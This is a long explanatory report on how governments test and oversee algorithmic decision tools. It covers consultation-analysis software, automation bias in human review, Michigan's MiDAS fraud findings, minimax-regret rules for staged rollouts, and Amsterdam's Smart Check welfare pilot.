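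That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own. Suppose a tool gets 40% of responses wrong, and each of two reviewers independently notices and corrects a quarter of its mistakes. Each reviewer will agree with the tool on 90% of responses, but the reviewers will agree with each other on only 85%. Judged by agreement, the tool appears to do better than the reviewers, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

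The scores also varied widely between phases. On replies organised through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 that reviewers scored against each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86. This large difference suggests that the score depends heavily on who reviews the replies and how they interpret the themes.

Some possible criticisms of the DWP test are weaker. Reviewers spent a median of only 19 seconds on each response, but most responses were short. Those they reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, so they had time to read them. Consult also performed almost equally well for people with and without a disability. When reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of the common themes, the themes moved by half a place on average. The ranking is probably accurate enough for a minister who wants to know what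 most people were worried about.

In Scotland, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) also found that Consult was generally good at matching responses to themes. Newer models may do better. Francis and colleagues found that models could identify between 46% and 80% of the themes that people had identified, depending on the model.

According to UK guidance described in *Evaluation Task Force flags new guidance on AI tools* (Dunton, 2025), many AI projects need more substantial evaluation than ordinary ones. The guidance also supports randomised trials. For a consultation, officials could be randomly assigned to two teams, one using an AI tool and the other working without it. An independent panel could then compare what the two teams told the minister.

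### The rare objection

A summary of consultation replies can rank the main themes correctly and still leave out an important reply. If HMRC had consulted the public about its child benefit check, most replies might have been about privacy or fraud, and only one might have mentioned the families in Belfast who fly home through Dublin. That reply would have been more useful to officials than many more about privacy.

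The usual tests would barely detect the omission. Missing one reply out of 10,000 hardly changes an F1 score, because F1 gives every response the same weight. The DWP test of theme rankings left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. On a question with 5,000 responses, 249 people could have made the same objection without affecting the result.

Two other findings from that test suggest that rare points could get lost. Reviewers added 19,047 themes that Consult had missed and removed only 6,498 that it had wrongly marked. They also chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, meaning that no theme covered a substantive point the person had made. Incubator for AI takes this low figure as a sign that the list included all the common themes. That seems fair, but about 3,200 responses still made points outside the list.

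Officials who read a random sample of responses will probably see the common points but can easily miss rare ones. If 5% of people raise an objection, an official needs to read only 59 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If three people out of 10,000 raise it, she needs to read about 6,300 for the same chance.

Human analysts have the same difficulty. They often draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and in large consultations they sometimes read only a sample. A language model can process every response, so it might find more rare objections if officials ask for them specifically. CAT, for example, looks for both the main themes and the rare ones, which DfT calls "golden insights".

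Officials could ask a model to list every response in which someone claims the proposal is illegal, relies on incomplete data or would put someone in danger, however few people say so. Staff could then read those responses in full, along with the ones that fit no theme. Reading the 3,200 in the DWP test at a minute each would take about 53 hours, which is little time to spend on a reform that affects disabled people's income.

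## Human review of algorithmic recommendations

HMRC staff, not software, stopped child benefit for about 14,000 eligible families. Having a person make the decision protects people only if that person can find the mistakes.

To catch an algorithm's error, a reviewer needs information the algorithm lacked, or a correct copy of any data that was wrong in its input. She also needs time to examine that information, the skill to interpret it, her employer's permission to overrule the software, and a reason to do so. If she must justify every override in writing but never has to justify agreeing, she will soon learn to accept the software's recommendations.

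Overrides can also make things worse. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer reverses a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *d* of its right ones. Her work reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*d*

Human review helps most when the software is often wrong. If the software gets 10% of 10,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who reverses 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones corrects 400 mistakes and makes 450 new ones. To reduce the total number of mistakes, she must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. If it is wrong half the time, she only has to do better than chance.

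This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a benefit agency may reasonably accept some extra overpayments to avoid cutting off eligible people.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's output when other information shows it to be wrong. An official makes an error of commission if she stops a payment because the software flagged it, even though payslips in the file show that the claimant is eligible. If she overlooks an obvious fraud because the software raised no flag, she makes an error of omission. Some people have the opposite habit, *algorithm aversion*, and ignore a program after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are.

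The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term *selective adherence* for following an algorithm's advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. An official might accept a fraud flag on a migrant's claim but question the same flag on someone else's. She would overrule the software often enough to look careful, but still accept its mistaken flags on migrants.

Prison staff in Catalonia see RisCanvi's assessment of a prisoner first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions of reoffending are correct. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 96.8% includes all the prisoners whom RisCanvi rated as low risk, and staff may have been right to agree about most of them. But officials can easily agree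 with an algorithm without thinking when they never have to enter their own opinion. One remedy is to make them record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people can find an algorithm's worst errors. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. A randomly selected group of 184 participants could change the recommendation, while the other 108 had to accept it.

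People who had to accept the algorithm's recommendation were wrong by 17.4 percentile points on average, compared with 18.0 for people who could change it. Those who could change recommendations changed 64% of the ones with smaller errors but only 60% of the ones that were wrong by 26 points or more, and the changes they made to the latter were smaller.

The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants had little chance of doing better. They had no experience of the task, got no feedback and had no information about the students beyond what the model used. They could not have told from the screen when a student had done much better or worse than those nine facts would suggest.

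### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all relevant information.

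Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining a wrong recommendation can make people trust it more. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

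His second argument is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can point to the human reviewer instead of having to show that its algorithm is accurate. Its managers can then blame the reviewer when the system fails, while taking the credit when it works. For example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

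The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decision, and if a score can change decisions, someone has to show that it is good enough.

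He wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human review works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. He says that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's second argument is stronger than his first. Many of the experiments supporting the first used simplified tasks or people without professional experience, and studies of experienced staff at work have had more varied results. The second argument holds even where review works, because an agency can still use the review to excuse a bad system.

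### Two scores for the same applicant

If officials simply follow the score they see, predictive multiplicity makes a person's outcome depend on which model the agency happened to choose. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, by Lee, Alvero, Kizilcec and Joachims, tests whether this happens through an experiment on 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in 2022.

Two models estimated each applicant's chance of admission from a university's past decisions. Both used the same method, but one was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. When tested on past applicants, the models had almost the same AUC (0.87 and 0.88 in one test, 0.81 and 0.82 in another). Each model then gave the new applicants scores from 1 to 10 based on their decile. The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap was about one and a half deciles.

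For each application, the researchers randomly chose which of the two scores to show admissions officers, who did not know which model it came from. If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have done better when the officers saw the higher one.

Any effect of the displayed score on admission was too small to detect. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.1. The difference did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, and it did not appear among applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

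This is good evidence that the choice of model did not have a large effect on admissions. A smaller effect could still matter to applicants, because an extra percentage point would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter. The experiment also can't show that the officers corrected errors, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. The officers may also have ignored the score, or used it but paid little attention to modest differences.

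Benefit work often lacks the conditions that probably protected these applicants. The officers were experienced, and they had letters of recommendation and school reports that the models didn't. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no applicant passed or failed because of it. In a fraud check, the official usually sees a case only because the algorithm flagged it. The official may also be a temporary worker with a short checklist and many cases waiting, as in the child benefit rollout. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on software.

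### Child protection staff who knew more than the model

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study whether officials notice wrong risk scores. Since August 2016, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect have used a tool that scores each family from 1 to 20, based mainly on county records. The staff then decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that the county will remove a child from the home is high enough, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

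For a time, the software wrongly read some inputs as zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff investigated 66% of all families the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been good ones, since more than half of the investigations of families whose scores were too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

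Staff were much worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the very top of the scale. This matters for benefits because a wrongly flagged claimant is in the same position as a family whose score is too high. Most of the displayed scores were also close to the recalculated ones, so the case does not show how staff would cope with a system that was usually wrong.

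De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they had heard the call, had the time and access to look up the correct records, and had done the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same skill. Another study of the county, by Cheng and colleagues, found that staff also reduced the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% it would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

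The best evidence that people and software can do better together comes from a randomised trial. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported to child protection services in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years.

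Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose score was available. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams did not investigate more families overall, so they seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate.

They also didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The score summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. According to Grimon and Mills, notes from the discussions suggest that the score freed workers from searching through old records and let them concentrate on what had changed. The tool had weaknesses that an attentive worker could correct. For example, a child with no history of contact with the service would tend to get a low score, but the law required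 an investigation if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse.

### Judges and risk scores

Studies of judges are less encouraging. A Kentucky reform used risk scores to set a recommended default for bail. Albright found that judges more often overrode the default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on white defendants in similar positions. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the recommendations more often. Human discretion therefore widened the racial gap in bail conditions. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence, but decisions alone can't show what the judges were thinking.

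Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool described earlier. Giving the scores to the court had little overall effect on its decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. However, as Grimon and Mills note, the trial evaluated only one judge, so another court might respond differently.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded to risk scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. Leniency towards the young isn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge may think that a young person deserves less blame, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure.

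Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most overrides by bail judges were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage, although a few judges did better than the algorithm. Sargeant and colleagues cite this as evidence about lenders, whom the study did not examine. An agency could give difficult cases to the people who override well, but nobody yet knows how to identify them in advance.

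### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud and impose penalties. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system decided some cases on its own, and staff took part in others. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the results for cases decided with and without staff.

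| | Computer alone | Staff involved |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,000 | 10,000 |

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier stage of the review. That stage covered more than 20,000 of the cases the computer had decided alone, according to Associated Press (2017).

Cases involving staff had far fewer reversals, but staff involvement may not have caused the whole difference, because the agency did not divide the cases at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA Reviewing Remaining Cases of Potential Fraud Identified by Computer* (2017) reports that the cases involving staff also included contact with the claimant. If a case reached staff because the claimant had replied, for example, it might have differed from other cases in other ways too.

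The agency reversed more than four in ten findings even when staff were involved. Staff likely made these errors because they began with the same bad data as the system. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a data-import fault often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. An official who sees only the incomplete record has little reason to doubt the accusation.

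Reviewers can reverse a fraud finding even when the agency did overpay the claimant. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) explains that reviewers first checked whether the agency had overpaid someone, then whether that person had tried to commit fraud. An honest mistake on a form could therefore lead to an overpayment without justifying a fraud penalty. To tell a mistake from fraud, someone usually has to ask the claimant what happened.

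The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### How good are people on their own?

Unaided officials make many mistakes too. Maestas, Mullen and Strand estimated in 2013 that for 23% of applicants for US disability benefits, the result depended on which examiner handled the claim. According to Grimon and Mills, most children in California whom child protection services first confirmed as victims of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

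Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with New York judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Green cites their work as part of the case for algorithms. In their simulation, following the algorithm could have cut released defendants' crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. But the simulation had no data on what jailed defendants would have done if released, and real judges might not have followed the algorithm.

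A fair test would randomly assign similar cases to officials working alone or officials using the software, with both groups handling their normal workload. If the law allows, a third group of cases would go to the software alone. Grimon and Mills could not include such a group, so they used simulations to estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

The test also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the decision. Hospital records are a good measure for child protection, because doctors treat injuries whether or not a social worker has visited. The number of fraud findings would be a poor measure in Michigan, since accusing more people would raise it. Researchers should count both wrongful accusations and missed cases, separately for each group, along with the time people spend waiting. They should also check that officials have the same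 goal the software was designed to achieve. For example, a judge may release a sick defendant despite a high risk score out of mercy rather than because of a bad prediction.

Agencies can monitor reviewers with less effort by adding test cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. This directly estimates what share of errors reviewers catch, which their overall rate of agreement with the algorithm can't show.

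### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Few agencies can afford a careful review of every case. With *selective abstention*, the software withholds its prediction when it is too uncertain, and a person decides without it. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by *entropy*,

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the predicted probability. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 50%. If an agency sets the limit at 0.9, it passes cases with a probability between about 32% and 68% to staff.

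Abstention does not catch errors that the model makes with confidence. If an import fault removes a claimant's payslips, the software may assign her claim a 97% probability of fraud and not refer it to staff. An agency that uses abstention should also have staff check a random sample of the confident predictions.

Human review delays decisions for the people whose cases go to staff. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 claimants belong to a group with many past records and 1,000 to a group with few. The model flags 10% of the first group and 30% of the second as uncertain, so staff receive 900 and 300 cases. The smaller group makes up 10% of claimants but 25% of the queue. If each review takes six weeks, claimants in the smaller group wait an average of 1.8 weeks, compared with 0.6 weeks for those in the larger group.

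Review queues can grow very long. In December 2022, Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site published by the Mackinac Center. Some of those claims were probably fraudulent, but any legitimate ones also went unpaid.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention may amount to indirect discrimination under UK law. A rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The agency has to show the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but the agency would need evidence that staff working alone make fewer errors in the uncertain cases. It would also have to explain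 why it couldn't recalibrate the model, set separate thresholds for different groups or use a less restrictive method.

One such method is *selective friction*. The official sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone goes through the same process, and the official keeps whatever information the prediction contains. Sargeant and colleagues consider this method easier to defend in law, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions.

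They worry most about favourable predictions. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant from a minority group will repay a loan, but marks the prediction as uncertain with a yellow flag because its data include few people like her. A lender who takes the flag as a warning about the applicant rather than the model may turn her down, when the software alone would have approved her. Officials may also stop noticing flags that appear too often.

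An agency using either method can log the model's uncertainty and the official's decision and reasons, then compare override rates across groups. It can also reduce the harm from delay by continuing to pay people while staff review their cases, as HMRC now does for at least a month. New applicants have no payments to continue, so the agency would need to offer them an advance or set itself a deadline for deciding.

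## Choosing and launching a policy when the model may be wrong

Even careful checking leaves some doubt about whether a new system will work, but officials have to decide whether to launch it and how widely. Suppose an agency has built software to check benefit claims. The software may work well, or it may wrongly cut off many people. A *staged rollout* begins with a limited number of cases and expands only if the system meets set conditions. If the software is faulty, this does far less harm than a full launch because the agency stops early. The drawback is that if the software works well, most people wait longer to benefit from it.

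| Net gain | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 100 | −300 |
| Staged launch | 60 | −20 |
| No launch | 0 | 0 |

### Three decision rules

*Expected value* weights each outcome by its probability. If the good state has probability *p*, a full launch is worth 400*p* − 300 and a staged launch 80*p* − 20. The full launch is best only if the good state is more than 87.5% likely, and not launching is best if it is less than 25% likely. This rule needs probabilities, but rough ones may be enough. An official who thinks the probability is somewhere between 30% and 85% should choose the staged launch without trying to narrow that range.

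The *worst-case* rule, or maximin, compares options only by their lowest outcomes. Here those are −300, −20 and 0, so the rule selects no launch. It needs no probabilities, but it would select the same option even if the good state were 99.9% likely. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that when people vote on replacing a familiar policy with an uncertain one, the worst-case rule keeps the old policy however they vote.

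Simeone describes a less extreme version, in which the agency considers only the worst case within a set of outcomes that has, say, a 90% chance of containing the true one. If the good state is 95% likely, the set can leave out the bad state, and the agency chooses a full launch. If the good state is 80% likely, the set must include both states, and the agency chooses no launch. This rule limits how often the result is worse than the agency planned for, but not how much worse it can be. In the first case, the agency still has a 5% chance of losing 300.

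*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one for that state. The regret of option *c* in state *s* is

regret = max over all options *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

where *w* is the net gain. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | Good state | Bad state | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Staged launch | 40 | 20 | 40 |
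| No launch | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The staged launch wins because its maximum regret of 40 is the lowest. The agency needs no probabilities to calculate regret, but it must know every available option, because regret in each state is measured against the best one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, adds that decision theory assumes people can list every possible state. If nobody has thought of a data-import fault, none of the three rules will protect the agency against it.

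Manski also shows that, under minimax regret, an agency that can treat people differently should divide them between two treatments when neither is certain to be better. Suppose the only choices are a full launch and no launch, and that gains and losses are proportional to the number of people covered. The agency would then apply the new system to a quarter of claimants. It would miss three-quarters of the gain of 100 in one state and incur a quarter of the loss of 300 in the other, so its regret would be 75 in both. A staged launch does better than this fixed split because the agency can learn from the first cases before it decides about the others.

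### When an extra option changes the answer

Suppose a software supplier proposes a fourth option, launching the system for every benefit at once, which would gain 400 in the good state and lose 500 in the bad one. The maximum regrets become 300 for the original full launch, 340 for the staged launch, 400 for no launch and 500 for the supplier's plan. Minimax regret now selects the original full launch, although its gains and losses haven't changed and the agency won't adopt the supplier's plan.

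The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that it matters in government because a company could propose an extravagant project to help another of its projects win. They also show that minimax regret can give different answers when officials consider projects separately and together. Suppose a project costs 3 in one state and prevents a loss of 4 in the other. The rule accepts the project on its own, but if officials consider two identical projects together, it accepts only one.

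In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski replies that this kind of consistency has no value in itself. The inconsistency never leads anyone to choose an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. The economist Jörg Stoye has set out conditions that only minimax regret satisfies. Under one of them, adding an option that is then rejected can change the decision only if that option would have been the best in at least one state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) relies on a similar condition.

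These replies are convincing if every option is real, because an agency that could gain 400 gives up a lot by starting slowly. They are less convincing if a supplier can invent an option, so officials should remove anything they would never do and settle the list before anyone calculates regrets. Anderson and Zachary suggest another defence: comparing each option with the median result instead of the best one.

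Anderson and Zachary still see some advantages in minimax regret over the worst-case rule. If every option does badly in one disaster, the worst-case rule picks the one that does slightly less badly there, even if another option would do much better everywhere else. When they assigned random costs between 0 and 1 to three options in two equally likely scenarios, the worst-case rule had an average cost of 0.343, compared with 0.329 for minimax regret.

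### How much electricity capacity to buy

National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter or less renewable power. It priced each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000 and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000. At those prices, an extra megawatt is worth buying if the country would otherwise be short of it for about three hours that winter.

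National Grid's analysis recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that only two of the 19 scenarios determined this figure, the one that required the most capacity and the one that required the least. Removing the other 17 would not have changed the result. Under fairly general conditions, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer whenever planners have only one quantity to choose.

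Officials therefore avoided arguing about probabilities, but they had to decide how extreme the scenarios should be, which is just as hard. National Grid examined this more thoroughly in 2017, after Anderson and Zachary had presented their analysis, and that year's recommendation held up. In 2021 the government's panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary propose, as a compromise, that planners specify only that each extreme scenario is less likely than the main scenario it is based on. More scenarios then affect the result, without anyone having to supply exact probabilities.

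### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

*Robust decision making* looks for policies that do well in many possible futures instead of trying to predict the most likely one, as Bun (2023), in *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, explains. Analysts take a proposed policy, find out when it fails, and improve it. In the earlier example of a new benefit, the office can process 800,000 claims a year. Its analysts could:

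1. Define failure, in this case as more than 800,000 claims.
2. Run the model on thousands of combinations of the uncertain inputs, without deciding how likely each combination is.
3. Search for what the failures have in common. They all occur when more than about 1.07 million people are eligible and more than about 67% of them claim. Roughly half of the combinations in that region fail, and none outside it do.
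4. Revise the policy. The office could arrange for temporary staff who can process another 100,000 claims, and call them in if early figures for eligibility and take-up approach those levels.
5. Test the revised policy on a wider range of futures. If a recession made 1.3 million people eligible and 75% claimed, the office would receive 975,000 claims and fail again.

Someone then has to decide whether preparing for such a recession is worth the money. Global sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that matter most, whereas the search in step 3 gives managers specific warning signs to watch for. But the search covers only the futures that analysts include, so searching a model of claims will not reveal a fault in the payment software.

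*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tested 100 climate policies in each of 100 states of the world and selected the one with the smallest maximum regret. Allowing for uncertainty about the model favoured faster cuts in emissions, so a cautious choice does not always mean waiting. To simplify the calculation, the researchers averaged results over many parameter values for each model structure, which could hide a policy's poor results at particular values.

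Governments also carry out policies imperfectly. *Neetyabhas* (Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues, 2026) simulates an epidemic among 1,000 people in which policymakers see inaccurate infection figures and their measures don't work exactly as planned. Masks and vaccination looked especially promising. This is a small proof of concept, so a government can't use it to decide how strict a lockdown should be, but simulating faulty implementation is a good idea. A similar simulation of HMRC's child benefit check could have tested what would happen if temporary staff skipped the payroll search.

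### Rules for a launch

A pilot should use the same data, rules, staff and order of steps as the later system. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), the usual theory of choosing policies from evidence assumes that researchers study the same setting in which the policy will apply. HMRC broke that assumption when it changed the staff after its child benefit pilot.

The pilot should also compare the new system with current practice, ideally by assigning cases at random to the old and new processes during the same months. If the agency compares this summer's results with last year's, a change in the economy or in who applies could make either process look better than it is.

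A cap on the number of cases limits the harm done before results come in. If half the flags might be wrong and staff can reverse 50 wrongful suspensions a week, the agency should allow no more than 100 flags a week. If each case takes six weeks to resolve, the agency will have opened 600 cases before it can judge the first week's results, so it should also be able to handle 300 mistakes. HMRC adopted a cap for its second child benefit rollout.

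Before they see any results, officials should agree on the conditions for stopping and name the person who must act on them. Otherwise, those who have worked on a project for years will find reasons to carry on. For example, an agency that expects 30% of flags to be wrong might plan to stop if at least 25 of the first 50 are.

| True share of wrong flags | Chance that the agency stops |
|---|---|
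| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 94% |

A test on 50 cases can detect a disaster but will probably miss a moderate problem. The agency should use the first 50 cases it opens, not the first 50 it closes, to avoid the bias in HMRC's early figures. It also needs separate figures for groups that could have unusual problems, such as families near a border.

The first action against a person should be easy to reverse. Each mistake then does less harm, so the agency can launch faster. If the software's flag leads to a letter instead of an immediate suspension, a full launch might gain 90 in the good state and lose only 25 in the bad one. Its maximum regret would be 25, which is lower than the staged launch's. It would also have the highest expected value whenever the good state was more than about 22% likely.

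Finally, the agency needs to test the system again after every change, including retraining, a different threshold or an extra source of data. Staff can do this without another full pilot by running old cases through both versions, examining the ones where the results differ, and then trying the new version on a small number of live cases.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers already reviewed every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or make unannounced home visits. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from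 facing debt collection.

The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included applicants' assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not their gender, nationality or age. Even so, the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had removed some variables in response to the council's concerns, but it continued the project.

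The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the bias against non-Western nationalities described earlier, the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

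Whether the original model appeared biased against non-Dutch or Dutch applicants depended on the measure. The city calculated the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports gives as 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. Among flagged applicants, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had been wrongly flagged. The city used the first measure because it wanted to share the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

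To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. Among the other applications, they did the reverse. The city had not checked for a gap between parents and other applicants, and the reweighting widened it. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

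In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications over several months. The bias reversed, and the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer. Lighthouse Reports found that the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation barely changed from the old process. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favourably that the model seemed to do better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, but that the city could not determine whether the model discriminated.

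The pilot's design makes it hard to say who is right. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old process, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The official record, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, may explain the disagreement, since it describes an employee checking whether each application the model flagged deserved investigation. This check would reveal wrong flags, but not which applications a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

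The pilot was also too small to measure bias well. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but chance would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one in five pilots even if the model treated men and women equally. The city would have needed about 7,000 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. The project manager wanted another 12 months, which might have been about long enough.

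Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended ending the project in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte. The city also helped outsiders find out what had gone wrong. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so journalists wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

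Stopping was reasonable, because the model had failed to reduce investigations and the city could not show that it was fair. Because the pilot was small, the model affected at most 1,600 applicants. A random comparison with caseworkers would have made the pilot much more informative for little extra money.

### What caution costs

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

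Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot can provide that certainty, and the caseworkers could not meet that standard either. It would be more useful to require that the new process treat no group worse than the old one does by more than a stated margin. The risk of correlated errors is a good reason to test software more strictly than people, but not to ignore the caseworkers' bias.

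Delay can also hurt people whom a system would have helped. In the Colorado trial described earlier, some children in the comparison group probably suffered injuries that the tool could have prevented. The county could not have known this without a comparison group, but once it had good evidence, each month of delay would have put more children at risk of preventable injuries.

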